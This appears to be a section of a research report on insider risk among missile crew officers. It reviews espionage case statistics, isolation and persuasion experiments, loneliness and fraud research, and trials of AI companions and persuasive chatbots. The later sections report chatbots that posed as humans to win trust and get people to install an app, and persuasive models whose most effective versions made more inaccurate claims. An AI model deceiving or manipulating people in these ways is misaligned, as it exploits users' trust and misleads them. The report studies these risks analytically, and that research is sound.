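Of the 207 people Herbig could classify, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 87, friends recruited 22 and relatives recruited 8. Foreign services therefore made the first approach in a little over a quarter of these cases.

Walking into an embassy is a normal way for a spy to start, contrary to what the OSI official assumed about Cooke. Herbig counted 58 people who began by contacting one. Such a volunteer has already decided to offer something before any outsider takes an interest in him. Embassy staff may then flatter or pay him, which can keep him going.

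Neither study breaks down motives by who made the first move, so neither shows what share of disgruntled offenders volunteered. The examples in both suggest that many did. Taylor and Snow describe Daniel Richardson, a soldier who phoned the Soviet embassy soon after the Army demoted him from tank instructor to tool room manager for being late too often. Edwin Moore, a former CIA employee who was bitter about not being promoted, collected ten boxes of classified documents and tried to sell them to Soviet diplomats. In such cases a grievance led someone to seek out an outsider, rather than just making him more receptive to one who approached him. This suggests that a force worried about resentful officers should pay attention to whom they contact as well as to who contacts them.

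Cases in which an outsider recruited someone are better evidence of the effect of attention. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, met a businessman named Tai Shen Kuo in 2006. Kuo befriended him, paid for trips and suggested he might become a partner in a consulting firm. Bergersen gave him secret information on arms sales to Taiwan. He believed it would go to Taiwan, but it went to China. Herbig lists money as Bergersen's first motive, followed by the wish to please a generous friend and the hope of a better career. If Kuo had offered only friendship, Bergersen might not have given him the secrets.

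Richard Miller, an FBI agent, best fits the idea of a disaffected employee won over by an outsider. He had a poor record at work, two suspensions for being overweight and a failing marriage when he met Svetlana Ogorodnikov in 1984. She told him she was a major in the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. They began an affair, and after three trials he was convicted of espionage. Miller claimed he had been trying to gain her confidence for counterintelligence purposes, but two judges did not believe him. His case shows that the pattern occurs, but Taylor and Snow found only eight people among their 139 whose primary motive was ingratiation, and not all eight were unhappy at work.

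Friends and relatives recruited 30 people, more than a third of the recruits. The test answers at Malmstrom also spread among people who knew each other. For a missileer with close ties to the crew force, a compromised colleague may be more persuasive than a stranger.

### The people who never appear in the records

All these figures cover only people the authorities detected. Taylor and Snow note that their list omits undetected spies, and those spies are unlikely to resemble the known ones. From 1976 onward, at least 16 people on the list phoned or walked into the Soviet embassy, and the FBI caught all of them by intercepting their calls and posing as buyers. A careful recruit with a trained handler is harder to find, so the true share of recruits is probably higher than Herbig's figures suggest.

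People who turn down an approach are also usually missing from the records. Taylor and Snow believed that a list of everyone the KGB had tried to befriend would be much longer than their list of those who gave in and were caught. Janos Szmolka, an Army warrant officer, is a rare exception. Hungarian intelligence agents approached him in 1977 while he was visiting his mother in Hungary, and he reported them and agreed to work as a double agent. DHRA includes him only because his work led to the arrest of a Hungarian courier in 1982. If he had refused and said nothing, there would probably be no public record of the approach.

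The largest group missing from the recorded cases is disaffected people who never do anything wrong. Disgruntlement had some influence on about 28 percent of Herbig's offenders, but this doesn't show that disgruntled people are more dangerous than others. To find out whether they are, researchers would also need to know how many people with similar jobs and clearances felt just as disgruntled and kept their secrets. Surveys of missileers suggest that such feelings can be very common in a workforce with few known spies.

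As an invented example, suppose there are 500 missile crew officers, half of them content and half disaffected. Suppose also that each year outsiders compromise 1 in 5,000 content officers and 1 in 1,000 disaffected officers.

| Group | Officers | Yearly risk for each officer | Expected cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 250 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.05 |
| Disaffected | 250 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.25 |
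| Total | 500 | | 0.30 |

The force would have about one case every three years, and 83 percent of the cases would involve disaffected officers. But 99.9 percent of disaffected officers would not be involved in a case in any given year, and about 99.6 percent would not be involved in one over a four-year tour. An investigator who saw only the cases would miss these officers and might conclude that disaffection was the warning sign to look for.

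The 83 percent would be just as misleading as a measure of how much disaffection raises the risk. The case files would look the same if 83 percent of all crew members were disaffected and everyone ran the same risk. In this example, we can tell that disaffection raises the risk only because we also know that 50 percent of the whole force is disaffected, a figure that isn't in any case file.

The invented risks, which average 6 in 10,000 a year, are also deliberately high to keep the arithmetic simple. Taylor and Snow write that fewer than 1 in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because an outsider could compromise an officer in ways that fall short of treason, but a realistic model of espionage would have far fewer cases.

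Even in this example, where disaffection multiplies the risk by five, it would be a poor way to identify dangerous individuals. Replacing all 250 disaffected officers with content ones would reduce the expected number of cases from 0.30 to 0.10 a year, so the Air Force would lose half its crew members to prevent one case every five years. If better conditions made the same 250 people content, and their risk fell accordingly, the Air Force would get the same reduction without guessing which of them was dangerous.

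## Research on whether isolation, boredom and grievance make people easier to influence

Experiments, unlike case records, can show whether isolation, boredom or grievance makes people easier to influence, because they compare similar people under different conditions. Psychologists began running such experiments in the 1950s and found that people shut away in monotonous rooms want to hear more from whoever is talking to them, but do not reliably believe what they hear. Research on loneliness deals mostly with fraud against older people, and research on grievance deals mostly with misconduct that involves no outsider.

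### Talks played to isolated students

According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, psychologists in Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University in Montreal paid students $20 a day in the early 1950s to lie on a soft bed in a soundproofed cubicle, wearing translucent goggles and cardboard gauntlets over thick gloves. The students grew restless, sang and talked to themselves, and welcomed any interruption, even a request to do mental arithmetic. Heron (1957), in *The pathology of boredom*, reported impaired thinking, childish emotional responses and hallucinations.

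Heron told Time that the work had a practical purpose, since people who watch unchanging radar screens for hours often miss a strange blip. Suedfeld's 1963 Princeton dissertation, *Conceptual and Environmental Complexity as Factors in Attitude Change*, instead traces the technique to an attempt to reproduce some of the conditions of brainwashing. Many Americans worried at the time that prisoners of war in Korea had changed their loyalties.

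One of the McGill researchers, Bexton, let students listen to recorded talks arguing that poltergeists, telekinesis and other psychic phenomena were real. Nine of the 14 isolated students asked to hear the talks again, compared with 2 of 17 controls, even though the controls earned extra money for each repeat. Both groups moved toward belief, but the isolated students moved further. Scott and colleagues found the same pattern in a similar experiment, in which students heard nine talks after 18 hours of isolation.

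The difference in requests was large, at 64 percent against 12 percent, but it is weak evidence that the students trusted the speaker, because a bored person may want to hear anything. In another of Bexton's experiments, isolated students asked for records that most other people found unpleasant.

The change in belief is more interesting, but Bexton remarked that most of the students had read little about psychic phenomena and knew little of the evidence, and their initial opinions were surprisingly neutral. A casual opinion about ghosts is much easier to shift than an officer's view of his duty.

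Suedfeld also describes an experiment with better comparison groups, which Gibby and Adams ran with psychiatric patients. After four hours of darkness and silence, the patients heard a 14-minute tape telling them that they were more likeable and worthwhile than they believed. Their opinion of themselves improved more than that of patients who had only the tape, only the isolation, or neither. Isolation seems to have strengthened the tape's effect, but the message was flattering and the listeners were psychiatric patients.

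### Soldiers who wanted to listen but did not change their minds

The Army paid for a much larger set of experiments at the Presidio of Monterey in California. Myers, Murphy and colleagues (1966), in *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, recruited soldiers who had just finished training and had passed physical and psychiatric screening. They picked 176 of the 401 volunteers at random to spend up to four days alone in dark, soundproof cubicles, and another 176 to live almost normally nearby. More than a third of the isolated men asked to leave early.

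In one of these experiments, researchers tried to change soldiers' opinions of the Turks. After 48 hours, 45 isolated men and 64 controls could play a three-minute recording as often as they liked for 75 minutes. The recording was factual but one-sided, and each man got the version that contradicted his existing view.

As at McGill, the isolated men asked to hear more. About 58 percent of them made more requests than the median, compared with 39 percent of the controls. But their opinions did not shift further than the controls' did, and may have shifted less. Averaged across the subgroups that Myers and colleagues reported, the isolated men moved about 3.0 points and the controls about 4.8, though this difference was not statistically significant. The more intelligent isolated men moved only about 1.8 points.

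The researchers suspected that isolation has two opposing effects. It makes a message more powerful, but a man who notices that someone is trying to manipulate him holds more firmly to his own view. This explanation fits the results, though the researchers came up with it after seeing them.

Another experiment tested whether isolation made soldiers more likely to conform. Each soldier, alone in a room, matched patterns of tones after hearing answers that he believed came from other soldiers but were recordings. The voices agreed on a wrong answer to six of the problems, and the soldiers went along with them about 30 percent of the time. Isolated men did not conform significantly more than controls. Isolation did seem to affect conformity among less intelligent men, but this comparison covered only the 49 men who had made mistakes during practice. By then, 19 of the 58 isolated men had dropped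 out, so the isolated and control groups may no longer have been comparable.

Myers and colleagues nevertheless listed "increased susceptibility to influence" among the effects of isolation in their overall conclusions. That claim is too strong for these two experiments, which found no general increase in conformity or attitude change.

### When isolation does change opinions

Suedfeld, who had seen the Army's early results, thought its study design had encouraged participants to resist. He chose 60 students with neutral opinions of the Turks and told them he was studying learning. Half spent nearly a day lying in a dark, quiet chamber. The others spent that time around Princeton, mostly in a library, and slept in the laboratory's basement. Then everyone lay in the dark and heard a single recording, which made a strong case for the Turks followed by a slightly weaker case against them.

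The isolated students moved an average of 2.5 points in the Turks' favor on a scale from 3 to 21, and the others moved 0.33. The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium-to-large effect. Both groups remembered about the same amount of the recording, so closer attention probably does not explain the isolated students' larger shift.

Suedfeld had sorted the students by how well they could combine conflicting information, and the effect differed greatly between groups. After isolation, the most rigid thinkers moved 4.2 points, while the most flexible moved 1.0, a change that could have been due to chance.

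Tetlock (1976), in *The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change*, tested attacks on cultural truisms, which are beliefs so widely shared that people seldom hear anyone dispute them. Subjects spent no time, 1 hour or 23 hours in isolation. The time in isolation made no difference to how far they accepted the message, how much their attitudes changed or how many counterarguments they produced.

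| Experiment | Who took part | Longest isolation before the message | Subject of the message | Did isolated people ask to hear more? | Did their beliefs change more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott and colleagues, McGill | Students | 18 hours | Psychic phenomena | Yes | Yes |
| Gibby and Adams | Psychiatric patients | 4 hours | Their own worth | Not tested | Yes |
| Myers and colleagues | Soldiers | 48 hours | Turks, against their existing view | Yes | No |
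| Suedfeld | Students | About 23 hours | Turks, with no strong prior view | Not tested | Yes |
| Tetlock | Volunteers | 23 hours | Widely shared beliefs | Not reported | No |

The simplest reading of these results is that isolation makes people easier to persuade about things they have no firm opinion on. Five experiments on different topics and different groups of people are too few to establish this, but it would explain why some found an effect and others did not.

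If it is right, isolation would do little to weaken a missileer's belief that he should not betray his country, but it might do more to change opinions he holds loosely. The missileers in the RAND focus groups, for example, were lukewarm about whether their own job was important, and an outsider might find that opinion easier to change.

The experiments may also exaggerate the effects of isolation. In 1964, Orne and Scheibe produced some of the supposed effects of sensory deprivation just by changing the cues about what kind of experiment people were in (Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill, 1991, *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues*). People may report feeling strange because they expect to. Suedfeld's cover story about learning gives some protection against this, but his isolated students knew they were in an unusual situation.

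None of these experiments tested boredom by itself. Most participants were also alone, in the dark and unable to move much. The studies are evidence about whether people welcome contact and change their minds, but no one asked the participants to break a rule, reveal a secret or neglect a duty.

### Isolation can make people withdraw

Some people respond to isolation by shutting others out. Myers and colleagues expected men isolated in cubicles to want stimulation, but in three experiments they were no keener than controls to hear music, a steady tone or white noise. They were much more determined than controls to stop a loud, unpleasant noise. In the last part of that test, 23 of 30 isolated men were still pulling a lever to turn it off, compared with 10 of 35 controls.

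Many of the men seemed to endure the cubicle by "virtually encapsulating themselves", as the researchers put it. They stayed silent and tried not to think about the outside world. Meaningful sounds excited them, but they also resented being reminded of a world they could not yet return to. A message from outside could therefore be both welcome and irritating.

Isolated groups can turn against outsiders too. The psychiatrist Nick Kanas and colleagues studied crews on Mir and the International Space Station and found signs that crew members took out their tensions with one another on mission control. Missile crews' loyalty to one another and distrust of their commanders look somewhat similar, though the Malmstrom investigation traced these to testing and absent leaders rather than to confinement.

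A crew at odds with headquarters is not necessarily suspicious of everyone. Mission control gives orders and checks the crew's work, which a friendly stranger does not do. Resentment of headquarters could even make a stranger more appealing, especially one who agreed that headquarters was the problem.

### Loneliness, exclusion and fraud

Much of the evidence that loneliness leaves people open to exploitation comes from studies of fraud. Fraud victims do something for a stranger, usually handing over money, which is closer to the conduct this report is concerned with than a change of opinion is.

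DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, surveyed 823 people aged 60 or older at addresses that US postal inspectors had linked to payments to mail scams. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 3, each extra point was associated with about 46 percent more incidents of fraud in the past year. A full point is a big difference, and a more typical gap between two people, one standard deviation, was associated with about 26 percent more incidents.

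Neither living with other people nor frequent contact with friends and family made a difference. DeLiema and colleagues suggest that victims may keep an offer secret from those around them, sometimes because the scammer tells them to.

These figures don't show that loneliness makes people more likely to be defrauded. The survey covered only households that had already responded to a scam, and it measured loneliness and fraud at the same time. Fraud can damage people's well-being and social lives, according to the 2026 review *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, so some victims may have become lonely afterward.

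Studies that follow people over time can help show whether loneliness precedes vulnerability or follows it. Han, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Interpersonal Dysfunction Predicts Subsequent Financial Exploitation Vulnerability in Older Adults*, questioned 26 people about every two weeks for six months. When someone became lonelier or less satisfied with their relationships than usual, their score for financial vulnerability tended to be slightly higher two weeks later. Higher vulnerability did not predict later loneliness or dissatisfaction to a statistically significant degree, but with only 26 people the researchers could easily have missed such an effect. They measured vulnerability, not actual fraud.

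In *Contextual and Social Predictors of Scam Susceptibility and Fraud Victimization* (2021), Sur, DeLiema and Brown used repeated interviews from a study of aging to simulate what would happen over seven years if people's lives improved. According to the Center for Retirement Research's *Lonely Seniors are More Vulnerable to Fraud*, the largest benefit came from raising everyone's well-being and minimizing their loneliness together. This is encouraging, but the simulation assumes that the statistical links are causal. An experiment that made people less lonely and then counted frauds would be far more convincing.

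Results from larger surveys are less clear. Lichtenberg and Sugarman (2016), in *Psychological and Functional Vulnerability Predicts Fraud Cases in Older Adults*, found that psychological vulnerability predicted new fraud cases over four years. Depressive symptoms were one of the predictors, but so was more education. *Exploring the Risks and Consequences of Elder Fraud Victimization*, which used the same national survey, found no single reliable predictor.

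Even a fairly good predictor of fraud mostly picks out people who won't be defrauded. In *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) gave 304 people a short questionnaire about their financial worries and awareness, and checked four years later who had reported fraud. The rate was 12.5 percent in the highest-scoring third and 1.9 percent in the lowest, so seven out of eight people in the riskiest group reported no fraud.

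The quality of someone's relationships may matter more than the number. In a study of 115 older adults, Han (2024), in *Financial Exploitation Vulnerability in Older Age*, found that vulnerability to financial exploitation was related to the depth of people's relationships but not to how many they had. Weissberger (2024), in *Age Modifies the Interactive Effect of Loneliness and Social Support*, found a weaker link between loneliness and vulnerability among people who felt well supported. But *Psychological, social, and health-related factors predict risk for financial exploitation* (2025) notes that research on social support is inconsistent overall.

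Exclusion experiments are better at isolating a cause, but their effects are mild. Usually, someone plays a simple computer ball-tossing game until the other players stop throwing them the ball. People feel worse afterward, even though the game hardly matters. Hales and Williams (2018), in *Marginalized Individuals and Extremism*, found that excluded people were also more open to extreme groups. Being open to a group just after a game is weak evidence that someone would join it, and even weaker evidence that they would do something harmful for it.

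### Grievance and harm at work

The evidence that grievance affects conduct is stronger than the evidence that monotony does. Organizational psychologists have often found that employees who feel unfairly treated report more theft, absence and deliberate slacking. Most of these findings are correlations from surveys, so the link may arise because difficult employees are more likely both to behave badly and to feel mistreated.

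Greenberg (1990) avoided much of this problem in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, a study of factories whose owner temporarily cut pay by 15 percent. Theft rose where pay fell, though less where managers explained the cut thoroughly and sympathetically, and it dropped once pay recovered. The workers' personalities presumably stayed the same throughout, so the pay cut and the way managers handled it probably made the difference.

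These workers stole without an outsider persuading them, so the study shows that a grievance can be enough to prompt theft, but not that it makes people easier to persuade. For missile crews, neglect and misreporting are therefore more plausible consequences of a grievance than serving a foreign power, because a resentful officer can skip a check without any outside contact.

In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, Shaw and Sellers (2015) treat grievance as part of a longer sequence. It begins with a person's existing dispositions, such as a history of breaking rules or trouble getting along with people. Personal, financial or professional stress then adds to these. The person starts to behave in worrying ways, and the organization responds badly, perhaps by ignoring the problem or by punishing the person in a way that deepens the resentment.

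This account explains why so few unhappy people do any harm, which makes it more believable than the idea that unhappiness alone makes people dangerous. It also gives the organization a chance to act before someone reaches the end of the path. In 2013 the missile force had several of the conditions, including stress, leaders whom crews were afraid to talk to, and a reliability program that could make asking for help feel like a punishment.

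But the critical path has the same weakness as the case records it draws on, because many loyal employees also have some stress, some odd behavior and a supervisor who could have done better. Following a large group of cleared employees over time could show how much each step adds to the risk, but serious breaches are so rare that researchers might wait decades for enough cases.

### How far the findings apply to missile crews

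A missile alert lasts about as long as Suedfeld's experiment, but missileers don't have to lie still in the dark as his subjects did. They have a partner to talk to and can watch television or study between alarms. None of the persuasion experiments tested a day of partial monotony with a colleague, so it is hard to say how much of the laboratory effect would occur under these conditions.

The studies at McGill, Monterey and Princeton also differ from missile duty in their timing, because people heard the message while they were still confined. A missileer on alert has no personal phone, so confinement would help an outsider only if its effect lasted until the officer got home. Time reported that some McGill students had headaches and could not study for up to a day after they came out. That might mean they were easier to persuade during that day, but nobody seems to have tested this.

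Screening probably makes missileers less sensitive to isolation than psychiatric patients, and perhaps less than students. The Army's soldiers are the closest comparison because they were young, healthy and screened. Isolation did not make them easier to persuade. *Sensory Deprivation Under Null-Gravity Conditions* reports smaller intellectual and emotional changes in an Air Force group than some earlier studies found. However, the researchers were unable to cut off as much stimulation as they wanted, which may explain the smaller changes.

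It is less certain that intelligence protects people from influence. The Army found hints that isolation made brighter men more resistant, but Suedfeld found no significant effect of intelligence among his students. Officers with degrees may therefore still be susceptible.

The loneliness findings might transfer better, since an officer can also be lonely off duty, when he has his phone. But the people in DeLiema and colleagues' survey were 78 on average, about half a century older than a typical missileer, and many were short of money. Younger people are not necessarily safer, since earlier Federal Trade Commission surveys, cited by DeLiema et al. (2018), found that fraud was most common in middle age and least common after 65. The larger uncertainty is whether missileers are lonely at all, which Hardison and colleagues did not ask. If the depth of relationships matters most, a missileer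 with one close friend on the crew force may be better protected than one would expect from his remote posting.

Training could help too. In 1961, McGuire and Papageorgis showed that people who first meet a weakened version of an argument are less affected by a stronger one later, an effect psychologists call "inoculation" (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023). In Tetlock's experiments, this kind of preparation worked even though isolation had no effect. A missileer who has already heard and answered the case against nuclear weapons should be harder to persuade than one who has never thought about it.

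It is less clear that inoculation helps against someone who offers company instead of arguments. Despite his training, General Carey spent time in Moscow with women he found suspicious.

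## Trials of AI companions and persuasive chatbots

Chatbot trials come closer than the isolation experiments of the 1950s and 1960s to testing how attention from an outsider affects people. The earlier experiments mostly used recordings, but a chatbot can reply to people, and researchers can randomly assign who talks to it. The trials show that a short conversation with a sympathetic chatbot makes people feel less lonely, and that a chatbot arguing a case can shift political opinions and prompt small actions. They provide little evidence on whether lonely, bored or aggrieved people respond more than others, and none tested whether people would break a serious rule when asked.

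### Short-term relief from loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports several experiments with people recruited online. In one, participants spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about 7 points after talking to either the chatbot or a person. It hardly changed after YouTube and rose by about 5 points among people who did nothing. Each group had only 32 to 58 people.

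The people who did nothing were the closest these experiments came to a bored group. Their loneliness rose after only 15 minutes without a phone or company, which suggests that idleness can make people want contact. But the researchers did not then offer them the chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether bored people benefit more from one.

Another group talked to a chatbot that posed as a human. Only 37 percent believed it was human, and the researchers analyzed only those 32 people. Their loneliness fell by about 10 points from an average of 43, while the group that knew it was talking to a chatbot had started at 34. This difference in starting scores is weak evidence that lonelier people were readier to believe the chatbot was human, because the group that did nothing started at 41 by chance alone.

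A longer experiment tested whether the relief lasts. For a week, 314 people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only answered questions about how lonely they felt. The first group's loneliness score averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 afterward. Each session helped, but the benefit does not seem to have built up. Over the week, loneliness fell at least as quickly in the comparison group as among the chatbot users, perhaps because people liked being asked how they were. After their sessions, chatbot users were significantly less lonely than the comparison group on only four of the seven days.

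De Freitas and colleagues also compared three chatbots that ran on the same language model: a caring companion, a businesslike assistant, and one that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not change significantly with the third. Participants rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion, 25 with the assistant and 12 with the limited chatbot. Feeling heard statistically accounted for much of the companion's advantage, although people who felt better for some other reason may also have judged it a better listener.

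The missileers in the RAND study seemed not to feel heard at work, so some of them might plausibly have enjoyed talking to an AI companion. But the participants in these experiments were not especially lonely, with typical starting scores in the mid-30s. The main results are also averages for everyone, so they don't show whether the loneliest people gained the most. Even if those people's scores had fallen furthest, part of the drop would be expected anyway, because people who score unusually high once tend to score closer to average the next time.

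The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which texting an AI companion every day relieved loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen peer. The peers had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. The review also cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion had better emotional and general well-being than students who did not. A missileer who likes his crew partner already has the kind of company that relieved loneliness more in the first study.

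The trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, involved people already in distress. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that their symptoms fell markedly over eight weeks and that they used the chatbot for an average of six hours. Distressed people are evidently willing to confide in software for that long. But because all the participants were distressed, the trial can't show whether distress made them more responsive.

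### Loneliness and heavy use over four weeks

The largest of the longer trials came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. At the end they measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

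The revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of these assignments. Over four weeks, neither a warmer voice nor more intimate conversation measurably made people lonelier or more attached to the chatbot. An earlier version reported that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users, but only after adjusting for how long they talked. Voice users talked for longer, and adjusting for something that the assignment itself changed can produce a misleading difference, so the null result is more believable.

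Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, and so did time spent with other people. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the season or the holidays could explain both changes, since the trial had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot.

The trial's better-known finding is that people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for their scores at the start. Because participants chose how much to use it, loneliness may have led to heavier use. Someone whose relationship broke up in the second week, for example, might have become lonely and started talking to ChatGPT more as a result. Fang was wary of people concluding that more use necessarily has bad effects, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*. Even the heaviest user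 spent only about 28 minutes a day with the chatbot, and the average participant spent about five.

Participants who became attached to others easily, or who avoided their own emotions, tended to be lonelier at the end of the trial. Those who had used companion apps before, or who trusted the chatbot more, tended to be more dependent on it. The researchers made many of these exploratory comparisons, so some of the results may be flukes. Loneliness at the start strongly predicted loneliness at the end, but this mostly means that lonely people stayed lonely, not that the chatbot affected them more.

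A more recent experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), gives better evidence about cause because it randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference persisted two weeks after they resumed using AI. Productivity was the most common use for 84 percent of participants, so the result is not mainly about companionship. The researchers suggest that even practical use may replace small interactions with other people, such as asking a colleague for help.

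*Living with AI Companions* (2026) similarly found that sustained use of AI companions predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people. Because people choose how much to use a companion, this is weaker evidence of causation than the deactivation experiment.

Loneliness is probably both a cause and a result of chatbot use. A conversation gives a lonely person some relief, so he has a reason to come back, and time with the chatbot may slightly reduce his contact with people. Both effects look small in these trials. They might be larger for someone who relied on a companion for months, but none of the trials randomly assigned lonely people to do so.

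### How far a chatbot can shift opinions

Some trials test whether chatbots can change people's minds, which is different from relieving loneliness. The largest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models that argued for a position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

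The average version of the chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at first. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. When the researchers went back to participants in the first experiment a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

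These are big effects for a nine-minute conversation, but they did not depend on the chatbot knowing or understanding the person. Giving it information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average. The chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Those told to use deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and the exchange of personal experiences, were less persuasive than those simply told to persuade. About a fifth of the claims were inaccurate, and the most persuasive versions tended to be less accurate.

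The two kinds of trial therefore give only limited support to the worry that an outsider could influence lonely people by paying attention to them. Companions relieve loneliness largely by making people feel heard, whereas the persuasive chatbots changed opinions largely by providing information. A system could do both, and trust built up over weeks might make its claims more convincing, but a nine-minute conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot can't show whether that happens.

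In a later study by the same research group, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models were more persuasive than ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. They beat the debaters by 4.6 points, largely because they wrote faster and at greater length. When the researchers limited an AI to messages of human length, written at human speed, it did no better than coached debaters.

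Its effects also faded. Among people who answered again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

This study has the most useful evidence on who responds. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether any of 14 participant characteristics changed the AI's advantage over human persuaders, and only two clearly did. The advantage was larger among people who initially agreed less with the position and among those who knew less about the issue. Neither characteristic is a sign of loneliness, boredom or grievance. However, the test measured the AI's advantage over humans, not its total effect, so a group that was easier for both AI and humans to persuade might not stand out.

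Some of a missileer's opinions, such as whether nuclear deterrence is worth its cost, resemble those in these experiments. A chatbot that argued against the mission might well shift such opinions by several points for a while. Missileers probably know more about nuclear weapons than the average participant knew about British policy, which could make them somewhat harder to persuade.

### A week with a friendly stranger

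A simulation of romance fraud is more relevant to the worry about missile crews. Romance fraudsters spend weeks building a romantic or friendly relationship online before they ask for money. David Slater's correspondent on a dating site asked for secrets instead. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people, mostly from a university community, exchange text messages with two strangers for a week. One was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an AI posing as a person. Participants knew only that the study was about how people form relationships online. They agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, and the conversations stayed platonic.

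On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. The AI persuaded ten participants (46 percent) and the humans persuaded four (18 percent). Participants also trusted the AI more and felt more connected to it, and one called its company "almost addictive." Participants sent the AI 70 to 80 percent of all their messages.

With so few people, the difference in compliance could be anything from fairly good evidence to little more than chance, depending on how many of the four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle app, and some people may have preferred the productivity app. The humans were doing this as part of their jobs and may have put in less effort than a criminal would.

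The study can't show whether lonely people were more compliant, because 22 participants are too few to divide into groups. The researchers also screened volunteers for severe distress, which probably excluded some of the people who would have been most informative. All participants had agreed to talk every day, so the results do not show who would have answered a stranger.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside fraud operations. These operations look for signs of loneliness and eagerness to connect, and drop people who reply rarely or remain doubtful. So experienced fraudsters seem to believe that lonely people are easier to exploit. Their belief is some evidence, but they haven't tested it, because they drop everyone else before learning how those people would have responded.

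The interviews also suggest that winning trust and asking for money are different tasks. Junior workers, many of them victims of human trafficking, handled the friendly conversation, and senior specialists took over to make the request. Insiders, whose income depended on the outcome, thought this second stage was too important to leave to a machine and did not assume that a trusting target would do whatever a chatbot asked. They may have been overcautious, and AI has improved since the interviews, which took place between 2022 and 2025.

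### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

The request to install an app was legal, free, routine and easy to reverse, yet more than half of the participants refused it after a week of friendly contact with the AI. Other experiments have asked for actions with slightly more at stake. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which involved 14,779 people, conversations with AI increased the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

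| Study | What changed | Immediate effect | Cost to the participant | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political opinion | 9.4 points on average | None | 36–42% left after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political opinion | 12.9 points | None | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* | Signing a petition | 19.7 percentage points | A signature | – |
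| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Giving to charity | 21 pence | At most £1 | None detectable after about 4.5 months |
| Gressel and colleagues | Installing an app | 46%, against 18% for humans | A few minutes | – |

*The app study had no group that received the request without a week of conversation, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the other effects.*

The petition study found no correlation between an AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behavior, so conversations that produced large shifts in opinion were not especially likely to produce action. This is a reason not to read the opinion changes in the table as a step toward changes in conduct. The finding could be reassuring, because an officer may come to doubt the mission and still do his job as before, or worrying, because he may do a small favor for a chatbot without changing his mind about anything.

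Breaking a serious rule differs from all of these actions in kind as well as size. Most people already mildly approve of giving to charity, so the AI only had to persuade them to give a few pence. A missileer who disclosed a secret would be acting against his training, his oath and probably his own view of himself. He would also risk prison, as Slater did. Participants in the experiments usually decided within minutes, but he would often have hours or days to reconsider, perhaps alongside a crew partner who would be appalled.

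The fading of the effects also matters, because a single conversation whose effect shrinks to two points after several months is unlikely to carry anyone through a long deception. But a companion used every evening could keep renewing its influence, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. None of these experiments tested months of repeated persuasion by a system the person regarded as a friend.

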